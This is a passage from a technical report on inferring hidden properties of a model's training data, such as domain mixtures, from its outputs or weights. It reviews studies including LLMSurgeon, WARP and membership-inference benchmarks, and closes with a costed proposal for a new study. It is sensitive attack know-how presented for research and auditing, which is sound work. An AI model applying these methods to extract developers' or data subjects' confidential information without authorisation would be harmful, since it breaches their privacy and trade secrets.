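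Classification can work even for sources that people find hard to tell apart. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) studied seven large datasets filtered in different ways from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. When asked whether texts came from C4 or FineWeb, two of these datasets, two machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time, and a small language model trained for the task was right about 87% of the time. The model seems to have relied on many slight differences in formatting, vocabulary and subject matter.

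Models learn these differences too. Mansour and Heckel took three models, each pretrained on a different one of the datasets, and used a classifier to predict which dataset the model behind each generated text was trained on. It was right 89.2% of the time, compared with 89.8% on the original texts.

They then estimated mixtures for two models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 330 billion tokens. With 2,048 generated texts per model, the estimates were close to the true shares for most sources. In one test, they applied a classifier covering seven sources to a model trained on only four of them. It correctly assigned almost none of the text to two of the absent sources, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. It wrongly assigned some text to the third, C4, which is a filtered part of Common Crawl, one of the model's four sources.

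### Correcting the classifier's mistakes

*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) is the most thorough study of this kind. Its method corrects for the classifier's known mistakes before estimating the mixture.

First, they train a small classifier on texts whose domain they know, using 5,000 documents per domain. They then run it on further labelled texts and record its average answers in a table called a confusion matrix. The entry C_ij is the average probability that the classifier assigns to domain j when the text really comes from domain i. Next, they prompt the target model neutrally, classify its output and average the answers to get a list of observed shares, p̄. If the true shares in the output are π, the observed shares should be

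$$\bar p_j = \sum_i \pi_i\, C_{ij}.$$

Finally, they invert this relation by searching for non-negative shares π that sum to one and reproduce p̄ as closely as possible.

As an original example, suppose the only two domains are web pages and code. The classifier assigns an average probability of being a web page of 95% to web pages and 20% to code. If the observed web share is 65%, the true share π satisfies 0.95π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.65, so π is 60%. With two domains, this is the same correction that would have fixed the estimates from Asian faces when the gender classifier misjudged them.

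The correction becomes unstable when domains are very similar. If the classifier gives web pages a 52% probability of being web pages and text from the other domain a 48% probability, an error of one percentage point in the observed share changes the estimate by 25 points.

The method assumes that the code a model generates resembles the code it was trained on, and likewise for other domains. This is only roughly true, since a classifier in Mansour and Heckel's study could tell original texts from generated ones about 90% of the time. But the correction can still work if the generated text preserves the differences between domains, as it mostly did in that study.

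Luo and colleagues measure success by overlap accuracy:

$$1 - \tfrac12\sum_k |\alpha_k - \hat\pi_k|,$$

where α_k is the true share of domain k and π̂_k the estimate. If the truth is 80% web and 20% code and the estimate is 70% and 30%, the overlap accuracy is 90%, because 10% of the data would have to change category to make the two agree.

The next table gives their results for models whose developers published the mixture. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the score for guessing that all domains have equal shares. This score is approximate for StarCoder.

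| Target model | Number of domains | Overlap accuracy | Guessing equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 6 | 95.1% | 35.1% |
| LLaMA-1 65B | 6 | 94.3% | 35.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 6 | 94.5% | 35.6% |
| Amber | 6 | 78.9% | 41.5% |
| Pythia 12B | 17 | 66.0% | 52.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 17 | 63.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 17 | 61.9% | 52.3% |
| StarCoder | 87 | 30.4% | about 25% |

Luo and colleagues compare their method with attempts to estimate the mixture by adding up the results of membership inference. These attempts mostly failed, and several of their scores are almost exactly what an estimate of equal shares would score. (The equal-shares score for StarCoder is inferred from the membership scores there, many of which are between 25% and 26%.) The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how good the new method is.

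With 17 domains, the method is only 10 to 14 points better than assuming equal shares. For Pythia 12B, it estimated that 49% of the data came from the web, when the actual share was 34%, and that 5% was full-text medical papers, when the actual share was 17%. The estimates for LLaMA-1 and OLMo-1B look impressive at first sight, but they cover only six broad domains.

The 87 domains for StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, were programming languages. The method estimated that Python made up 27% of the data when the true share was 9%, and that Java and JavaScript were absent when together they made up almost 23%. Luo and colleagues note that the mean absolute error was only 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, but estimating zero for every language would have given a smaller error of 0.011, which is the average language's share.

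How the analyst divides the data matters as much as the number of domains. The six-domain tests treat C4 and the rest of Common Crawl as one category. When Luo and colleagues separated them, the score for LLaMA-1 7B fell from 95% to 42%. The correction described above is unstable when sources are very similar.

The correction contributed little to the best results. The score for LLaMA-1 7B was already 93.4% without it. The prompts mattered more. For OLMo-1B, neutral prompts scored 94%, while prompts that asked for explanations scored 23%. For Amber, neutral prompts did worse than prompts for explanations or conversation, which scored about 92%. An analyst who doesn't know the true mixture can't tell which style suits a particular model.

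Some of the remaining error may come from a mismatch of units, although this is a conjecture. Developers usually state a mixture as shares of tokens, whereas the method averages over generated texts. If half of a model's tokens came from 100,000-token books and half from 1,000-token web pages, only about 1% of the documents would be books. For the Pythia models, the method did underestimate some sources with long documents, such as medical papers and court opinions, and overestimate some with short ones, such as emails. But it estimated the share of books for LLaMA-1 7B almost exactly.

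### A better baseline than equal shares

Web pages are widely known to dominate the training data of most general-purpose language models, so a more demanding test would compare the method's estimates with a guess that a new model has the same mixture as an older one. Luo and colleagues do not report this comparison, but their published shares are enough to calculate it.

| Target model | LLMSurgeon | Guess based on an older model | Older model |
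|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.5% | 90.7% | LLaMA-1 |
| Amber | 78.9% | 81.2% | LLaMA-1 |
| OLMo-2 | 89.2% | 84.3% | OLMo-1B |
| OLMo-3 | 86.4% | 87.6% | OLMo-1B |

The guesses in this table are original calculations. They beat the method on two of the four models and come within five points on the other two. The choice of older model matters, since guessing OLMo-2's mixture for OLMo-3 would have scored only 81.3%. Even so, most of the apparent accuracy with six domains can be achieved without access to the target model.

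OLMo-3 is the most informative of the four because Luo and colleagues fixed all their settings before testing it. Its developers had raised the share of books to 12.6%, from 1.5% in OLMo-2, which is the kind of change an outsider would want to discover. The method mostly missed it, estimating 3.4%. It also estimated Wikipedia's share at 8.3%, when the true share was 0.04%.

The team also trained three small GPT-2 models on its own data mixtures, which avoids the problem of similar recipes. On a web-heavy mixture, the method scored 88%, while guessing equal shares for all seven domains would have scored 54%. On a mixture with 70% books, the method scored 50% and the guess would have scored 44%. On a balanced mixture, the method scored 76% and the guess would have scored 83%. The seven domains included both C4 and Common Crawl, which may explain part of the error.

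The web-heavy result shows that the estimates contain some information about the mixture. But an outsider could not rely on them to notice that a developer had doubled its use of books, and the scores of 94% and 95% make the estimates look more reliable than they are.

### Reading the mixture from the weights

The best attack on a property unrelated to the task, which detected wavy hair, used a classifier's weights. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, July 2026) estimates the data mixture of a fine-tuned language model, also from its weights. The attacker needs some labelled examples from each domain and both the original and fine-tuned models, which is realistic for many open models.

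The method looks for examples that would have pushed the original model in the direction it actually moved. It has four steps.

1. Blend the weights of the two models in different proportions, such as 90% original and 10% fine-tuned. This gives 15 artificial stages between them, which stand in for the real stages of training that the attacker never sees.
2. At each stage, calculate how each labelled example would change the weights if the model trained on it. Measure how far this change points towards the fine-tuned model. If g is the gradient for the example and v is the direction from the current stage to the fine-tuned model, the score is

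$$\frac{\langle -g,\, v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

3. Average the scores for each domain. A domain that made up much of the fine-tuning data should tend to have a high average.
4. Convert the averages into shares, either with a fixed formula or with a small neural network trained on other models whose mixtures the attacker knows.

The team tested this on two small models, BERT and GPT-2, with four text collections. For each model and collection, they fine-tuned 40 copies on 5,000 examples with different known mixtures. The errors below are averages over the four collections, and an error of 0.046 means 4.6 percentage points.

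| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Adding up membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| *WARP*, fixed formula (best version) | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| *WARP*, trained network (best version) | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The method works well on BERT and moderately well on GPT-2. The trained network needs example models, 32 in each round of these tests, which makes it a kind of shadow-model attack. The fixed formula does not need them, but on BERT it was less accurate than adding up the results of membership inference. The paper's text nevertheless describes it as better than all the baselines.

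Surprisingly, the artificial stages worked better than real ones saved during training. The team suggests that real training follows a noisier path, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

The "domains" in these tests were each dataset's label classes, such as the topic of a news article or the number of stars in a review. If the models learned to predict those labels, as the setup suggests, then the mixture is how common each class was, which is closely tied to the task. The results therefore do not show that a language model's weights reveal properties unrelated to the task.

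They also do not show that the method would work on a large model. Modern developers train models in several stages with different goals, so a straight line between the first and last versions may be a poor approximation of the path in between. The team lists this as an open problem.

In *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (November 2026), Biggs and Soro pretrained 300 GPT-2 models with 51 million to 355 million parameters on known mixtures of web text, books, mathematics, code and French. They found that differences between the models followed differences in their mixtures. They aimed to generate a new model's weights from a chosen mixture, but researchers could also use the collection to test attacks that infer the mixture from pretrained weights.

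### Does a domain share count as a breach?

Most of these targets meet two of the three conditions in De Cristofaro's question. A single organisation trained each model or tokenizer, and the attacks worked at a scale far larger than any in the earlier literature. OLMo-1B, for example, was trained on a collection of about three trillion tokens.

The third condition, independence from the task, is the problem. A pretrained language model has the task of predicting text of every kind in its data, so it has to learn how common each kind is. Let α_i be the share of domain i, and let p_i(x) be the probability that a text from that domain begins with x. After reading x, an ideal model gives domain i the probability

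$$\frac{\alpha_i\,p_i(x)}{\sum_j \alpha_j\,p_j(x)}.$$

With no preceding text, the probability an ideal model assigns to category i is α_i, that category's share of the training data. The mixture matters much less once the subject is clear. If an opening line is 10,000 times as likely in code as in other text, an ideal model will assign a 99.9% probability to code following when code is 10% of its data, and 99.99% when it is 50%. The mixture therefore hardly affects the model's predictions in everyday use, but its effect is visible after a neutral prompt.

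Tokenizers are an even clearer case. Byte-pair encoding merges frequent combinations in the training data, so the order of its merges directly records which combinations were most frequent.

The 2020 definition excludes what a useful model has to reveal, so a domain share is a weak example of a breach. So are narrower properties, such as the share of pages about one performer, if they are visible in the text the model learns to predict. A property that leaves no trace in the text, such as whether the developer paid for the text, would be independent of the task, but an attacker could not infer it from the model.

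A developer might still regard the loss as serious. Finding a good mixture takes expensive experiments, and a competitor who could infer the mixture from the finished model would avoid paying for them. The speech-recogniser scenario of 2013 involved the same kind of loss.

### Auditors and the models people actually use

Much of this literature presents mixture inference as a way to hold developers accountable. Hayase and colleagues suggest outsiders could use it to find languages a developer has neglected or look for signs of copyrighted books. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the same tools could help competitors copy a developer's secret data mixture, but think the public benefits are greater.

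Luo and colleagues tested their method as an audit for toxic text. They trained three GPT-2 models on about 12 billion tokens each, after replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of the data with material from a collection of toxic prompts. The method estimated 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%, which ranked the models correctly but was two to three points too high each time. An auditor could subtract such a steady error, but the team did not report the estimate for a model with no added toxic text. If that estimate is also two or three points too high, the method could not reliably distinguish a clean model from one with 2% toxic data. The team recommends the method only as a way to decide, with few resources, which models to examine more closely.

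An auditor who has the training data can avoid most of these problems. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) describes a quick way to check large text collections for pornography, gambling and similar material by training tokenizers on samples. It found that such pollution was widespread in 11 open Chinese collections but varied greatly. The method involves no attack, since the collections are public.

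Closed products pose a further difficulty because they have gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave like an assistant. Luo and colleagues' benchmark included only base models, which have gone through pretraining alone. Mansour and Heckel observed that a post-trained model given a neutral prompt will often just greet the user and offer to help. An auditor who counts the texts it generates may learn more about how the company wants the assistant to behave than about the pretraining data.

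Mansour and Heckel measured part of this effect. They trained a classifier to distinguish two web datasets and tested it on text from two models, each pretrained on one of them. It was right 97.4% of the time for the base models and 89.1% for versions trained to follow instructions. Traces of pretraining clearly survive, but a drop of this size could badly distort an estimated mixture. To illustrate with an example not taken from the paper, suppose a model learned equally from both datasets and all the extra mistakes went in one direction, so that the classifier recognised 99% of the text from one and 79% from the other. The model would appear to have learned 60% from the first and 40% from the second. Correcting for the classifier's errors on the original texts would not fix this, because it makes few mistakes on those.

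These experiments used fairly light post-training. Luo and colleagues list heavier post-training as a limitation of their method and do not test it. Developers could also change the shares deliberately, using something like the preference training that hid the proportion of women in a medical chatbot's data.

However, an assistant's output can contain evidence about post-training itself. Mansour and Heckel asked seven popular models to answer questions from OpenHermes, a public collection often used for instruction training, and trained a small classifier to tell their answers apart. It succeeded for every pair except OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, where it was wrong 48.7% of the time, close to chance. A much stronger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time on this pair. On questions from two other collections, the same two models were much easier to distinguish. One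 explanation is that DeepSeek's developers used GPT-4o's answers to the OpenHermes questions as training data. When Mansour and Heckel fine-tuned a different model on 30,000 such answers, the stronger classifier's accuracy in distinguishing it from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. This makes the explanation plausible, but confirming it would require DeepSeek's own records.

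## December 2026: the untested settings and a study that would settle the question

No published experiment seems to combine central training, large scale and a property that is independent of the model's task. The most recent tests are not much closer to this combination than earlier ones.

In *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, Naidu (2026) tested a defence for classifiers on six datasets. The main census dataset covers 195,665 people in California, and the network that predicted their incomes had three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons. Naidu trained each model on a single group, such as men, and then fine-tuned it on the other, so the test compared only ratios of 0% and 100%. Naidu also treated accuracy gaps between the two groups as undetectable if they were below 10 percentage points, which could hide a leak. The defence cut the gap between men and women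 from 14.3 points to 2.5, but with 5,000 test records per group, an attacker could measure a 2.5-point gap quite reliably. If the gap's direction depended on the training data, the attacker could use it to infer which group the model was first trained on.

*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) predicted the mixture of data that language models were trained on from their weights. The models had only 90,000 to 150,000 parameters and were trained on varying shares of Shakespeare, simple stories and Wikipedia. The best method had an average error of 12 percentage points. If the mixtures were drawn evenly from all possible ones, guessing a third for each source would be off by 19.8 points on average. Methods that read the weights as one long list had errors of 19.5 to 19.9 points, about the same as that guess.

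The main obstacle is a harder version of the neuron-order problem from 2018. Each attention head (a component that combines information from different words) has two tables of weights, W_q and W_k, that affect the output only through their product. For any invertible table G,

$$(W_q G)\,(W_k G^{-\top})^{\top} = W_q W_k^{\top},$$

so infinitely many sets of weights compute the same thing. Wolanowsky and colleagues turn the weights into a graph that stays the same under such changes, but they expect that much larger models will need new methods.

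### What nobody has tested

The table combines these results with those of the earlier sections. "Small scale" means that either the training data or the model was small.

| Model and property | Independent of the task? | Training data | Model size | Access | Attacker's data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier: wavy hair | Yes | Probably tens of thousands of photographs | 8 layers | Weights | Same source | Small scale only |
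| Image classifier: wavy hair | Yes | Probably tens of thousands of photographs | 8 layers | Queries | Same source | Tried, close to chance |
| Classifiers: sex, age or race | Partly | Up to about 200,000 records | Mostly small | Weights or queries | Same source | Small scale only |
| Classifiers: any property | Either | Millions of records | Any | Any | Any | Untested |
| Image generators: share of men | No | 1,000–50,000 pictures | Small | Queries | None needed | Small scale only |
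| Image generators: any ratio | No | Billions of pictures | Large | Queries | None needed | Untested |
| Fine-tuned language models: patients' sex or illness | Partly | 6,500–50,000 dialogues | 7–8 billion parameters | Queries | None, or same source | Small scale only |
| Tokenizers: shares of languages | No | 10 gigabytes of text and more | Not applicable | List of merges | Same or different source | Shown |
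| Pretrained language models: six broad domains | No | Up to trillions of tokens | 1–65 billion parameters | Queries | Partly different sources | Shown, but often no better than an informed guess |
| Pretrained language models: three text collections | No | Small collections | Up to 150,000 parameters | Weights | Same source | Small scale only |
| Pretrained language models: a property unrelated to the text | Yes | Any | Any | Any | Any | Untested, probably impossible |
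| Assistants after ordinary post-training: any ratio in the pretraining data | Either | Any | Any | Any | Any | Untested |

Any property visible in the text is part of a pretrained language model's task, so testing task independence requires a model with a narrower task, such as a classifier.

The closest evidence on post-trained models comes from *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, but the post-training in that paper was designed to hide the ratio. Ordinary post-training, meant to make an assistant helpful, might hide the ratio as a side effect or leave it detectable.

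The attack on tokenizers still worked when the attacker's text came from a different source than the trainer's, but no study seems to have measured how such a mismatch affects attacks on classifiers.

Attackers who don't add records of their own have mostly failed to estimate rare properties. In the alignment study's medical-calculation test, for example, the true shares were 3% to 7%, but the generation attack on undefended models trained only on answers was off by 20.8 percentage points on average. The word-frequency attack was off by 0.9 points, slightly better than the 1.3 points for a constant guess, but the test had only nine target models.

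### Lessons from membership inference

Research on membership inference faced the same computing demands and has already reached a useful scale. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and one billion parameters. For each attack, they trained 128 shadow models, each on a random half of a pool of web pages from C4, so each page was in the training data of about half the models. The attacker then checks whether the target model's error on a page is closer to the errors of the shadow models trained on that page or to those of the other shadow models.

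Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. The largest models each had 1.018 billion parameters and trained on 20.4 billion tokens, so training 128 of them took about 1.6 × 10²² operations.

Under typical training conditions, with a single pass over the data, the AUC never reached 0.7. It also varied oddly with size.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
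| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The team had expected roughly the same result at every size, because the training data grew in proportion to the model. Comparing only the 85-million and 489-million models would have suggested that larger models are safer, while comparing only the 489-million and 604-million models would have suggested the opposite.

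The pattern became clearer when the team varied model size and training set size separately. With the training set fixed at 8.4 million pages, larger models were more vulnerable. With the model fixed at 140 million parameters, the AUC peaked at 0.753 for about a million pages and was lower for both much smaller and much larger sets. A study of property inference should therefore vary the number of records and the number of parameters separately, testing more than two values of each.

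These models can't be reused to study property inference because random halves of a pool of 20 million pages have almost identical property ratios, typically within about a hundredth of a percentage point of the pool's.

Other work on membership inference has exposed serious errors in how researchers tested attacks. A popular benchmark used Wikipedia data from before 2017 as training records and data from after 2023 as the comparison, so an attack could succeed by recognising newer topics. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, note that "blind" methods, which never use the model, can beat published attacks on such benchmarks. Their benchmark compares texts used before a fixed point in a model's training with texts used afterwards. Both sets come from the same distribution, so blind methods have no difference between them to exploit.

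*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched the two sets of texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date, and removed comparison texts that overlapped heavily with the training data. A blind classifier that saw only the words in each text then had an average AUC of 0.50, equivalent to guessing, as expected for matched sets. The best of 18 real attacks averaged 0.68. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the sets, the AUC of some attacks moved by as much as 0.42, far more than the 0.18 difference between the best attack and guessing.

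They found that data from the middle stage of training was the easiest to detect because it included a set of unusually detectable school mathematics questions, not because of the stage itself. Suri and Evans's replication of an earlier census attack showed similar problems in property inference.

### A proposed study

The following design is an original proposal that nobody has carried out. It uses C4, which has about 365 million pages, and a classifier that reads a page and predicts whether its web address ends in ".com". The addresses supply the labels, so nobody has to label pages by hand. The trainer removes the addresses from the text.

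The main property is British spelling, assigned at random:

1. Keep only pages with at least one word that British and American writers spell differently, and convert them all to American spelling.
2. Set aside 100 million pages for the trainer and 50 million for the attacker, with no overlap.
3. For each target model, draw a training set at random from the trainer's pages, half of them from ".com" addresses.
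4. Convert a random share of these pages to British spelling. This share is the hidden ratio.
5. Cut every page to the same number of tokens, since "colour" may take more tokens than "color", and train the classifier.

Random assignment makes the spelling independent of the label and of everything else on the page, so the best prediction for a page is the same whatever the ratio. This independence is a stricter condition than zero correlation with the label, and wavy hair may not meet it.

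Testing three natural properties would show how leakage changes as a property's correlation with the task increases. The trainer would measure each correlation rather than assume it.

| Property | Correlation with ".com" | Effect on the best predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Random British spelling | None | None |
| Pages about health, balanced so that half are ".com" | None | Probably some, because words such as "donate" may be a different clue on these pages |
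| Pages about travel | Probably weak | Some |
| Pages that list prices | Probably strong | Strong |

The number of training pages would rise in tenfold steps from 50,000 to 50 million, and the number of parameters from 10 million to one billion, giving 12 combinations. Each classifier would train until its accuracy on new pages stopped improving.

The attacker always has 50,000 pages in one arm of the study and as many pages as the target's training set in the other. Theory suggests that this difference matters a great deal for a property like random spelling. It also affects shadow models, because an attacker with 50,000 pages cannot properly imitate a model trained on 50 million. They could train on less data or repeat their pages a thousand times, but repetition changes a model. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model on about 500,000 pages, the AUC of membership inference rose from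 0.60 after one pass to nearly 1.0 after 13. The attacker should be free to use whichever approach works best on practice targets built from their own pages. A smaller test could measure the effect of a different source by giving the attacker pages from FineWeb instead of C4.

Researchers could also train language models on the same pages to predict the whole text. Predicting British spelling would then be part of the task, so attacking these models would show how much the task matters when the data are identical. Fine-tuning some of them into assistants on a public instruction dataset and repeating the attack would test the effect of ordinary post-training.

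Rare properties need a separate run, with British spelling on 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of pages. At 0.01%, a training set of 50 million pages contains 5,000 British ones. An attacker who estimates that share by counting a language model's outputs needs about a million of them to get within about a tenth of the true value. The labels must also be almost perfect, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one American page in a thousand would make the share look eleven times its true size. Spelling is convenient here because it can be checked with a word list.

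### Controls

The target models would have four true ratios, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, in equal numbers, so that an attacker can't score well by always guessing the same ratio. Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 20 percentage points and wouldn't show whether the true ratio is above or below half. The shadow models would have ratios of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, so the attacker would have to generalise to ratios that none of the shadow models have.

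The study also needs some weaker attackers for comparison:

- **No target model.** This attacker guesses from public knowledge, such as the published mixtures of older models. In the spelling test such a guess is just another constant, but in any test with natural ratios it is the score to beat.
- **The model before fine-tuning.** Where a target starts from an existing model, the attacker runs the same attack on that model, to check that the answer doesn't come from pretraining.
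- **The wrong base model.** This attacker builds shadow models with a different design or starting point from the target's, a mistake that badly weakened the word-frequency attack of Huang and colleagues on answer-only models.
- **A blind attacker.** This attacker sees the number of training steps and the size of the training file, but not the model. If they do better than chance, something other than the ratio differs between the training sets.

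The study should test attacks on both the weights and the outputs of each target model, including the KL attack of Suri and colleagues, because one failed attack is weak evidence that a model leaks nothing.

### How many models, and at what cost

Membership inference can test millions of pages on a single model. Property inference gets only one test from each target, because each has one true ratio. If an attack is right 90% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy with m targets is

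$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{m}},$$

which is 6.7 percentage points for 20 targets and 3 points for 100. Suppose the true accuracy falls from 90% to 80% when the training set grows tenfold. With 20 targets at each size, the standard error of the difference is 11 points, so the study could easily miss the fall. With 100 it is 5 points, which is just about enough. The proposal therefore uses 100 targets for each combination of size and property, 25 at each ratio.

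At the largest size, a page has about 400 tokens, so 50 million pages contain about 20 billion. One training run of a billion-parameter model then takes

$$6 \times 10^{9} \times (2\times 10^{10}) = 1.2\times 10^{20}$$

operations, and 40 shadow models take 4.8 × 10²¹. On a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, this is about 3,300 hours of work, or $10,000 at a rental price of $3 an hour.

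The 100 targets are the larger expense. The largest combination takes 2.2 × 10²² operations for the targets and 40 shadow models in each arm. The 11 smaller combinations add about a quarter more, for a total of 2.7 × 10²². That is less than twice what Hayes and colleagues needed for the shadow models in their largest attack. At the same prices, one property costs about $55,000 and all four about $220,000, assuming one pass over the data. The language models would roughly double the cost.

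The study could train fewer models by assigning all four properties, each with its own ratio, to the same models, but one property might then mask another or be mistaken for it. Another option is to train 100 models and use each in turn as the target, with the other 99 as shadow models. Hayes and colleagues did something similar to measure how much their results varied. For property inference, the attacker's data would again overlap with the trainer's, so this design is suitable only for a pilot.

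The proposed study would be unaffordable for frontier models. If training one such model takes 10²⁵ operations, training 40 takes 4 × 10²⁶, over 80,000 times as much as the 40 shadow models in the proposal. At the same rental price, this would cost more than $800 million. Nobody could measure the attack's accuracy either, because there would be only one target.

Outsiders would need cheaper substitutes:

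- **Smaller shadow models.** Shadow models slightly simpler than the target worked on census data, and the proposed study could check whether 100-million-parameter shadow models work against billion-parameter targets.
- **Extrapolation.** If accuracy changes smoothly over several sizes, it may be reasonable to extend the trend to larger models. The uneven results of Hayes and colleagues are a warning against doing this with only a few points.
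- **Further training of an open model.** This is much cheaper than pretraining, but it measures what fine-tuning leaks.
- **Existing collections.** Biggs and Soro's GPT-2 models could serve for a first test of attacks on weights, but their mixtures consist of domains, so they can't test task independence.
- **Attacks without shadow models.** Counting outputs works for generators, and the correction used by Luo and colleagues needs only a small classifier. Neither method can be used on a classifier.

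### What would count as an answer

The main result would be the attack on random spelling in the largest classifiers, which have one billion parameters and 50 million training pages. The attacker must judge whether more or less than half the pages use British spelling. An attacker who guessed would get at least 60 of the 100 targets right only about 3% of the time.

| Result for random spelling | Meaning |
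|---|---|
| At least 75 right using queries and 50,000 auxiliary pages | Yes, even for outsiders who can only use the model |
| At least 75 right, but only from the weights | Yes for models whose weights are public |
| At least 75 right, but only with as many pages as the trainer | Yes for attackers with comparable data, such as large competitors |
| Fewer than 60 right with every method, and at least 90 right for pages that list prices | No, for the attacks known in 2026 |
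| Any other result | Undecided |

A yes should also require an average error below 10 percentage points, half the error of guessing the same ratio every time. Otherwise, an attack that can only sort the ratios into high and low might count as a yes. The condition about prices guards against a false no, because an attack that can't detect even a strongly related property is probably a poor attack.

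The trend in accuracy also matters. If the attack were right about 95 targets with 500,000 pages, 88 with 5 million and 76 with 50 million, it would still count as working in the largest test, but the leak would be shrinking and might disappear with a billion pages. If accuracy stayed level across the last two steps, the result would be much more worrying for large models.

The attack might also detect the share of health pages but not the share of British spelling. The answer to De Cristofaro's question would then depend on the property. A large classifier would leak a property that is uncorrelated with its labels only if the property changes the best predictions. Under the theory in *Distribution inference risks*, this is the most likely result for attackers who can only send queries, but the theory is a much weaker guide to attacks on the weights.
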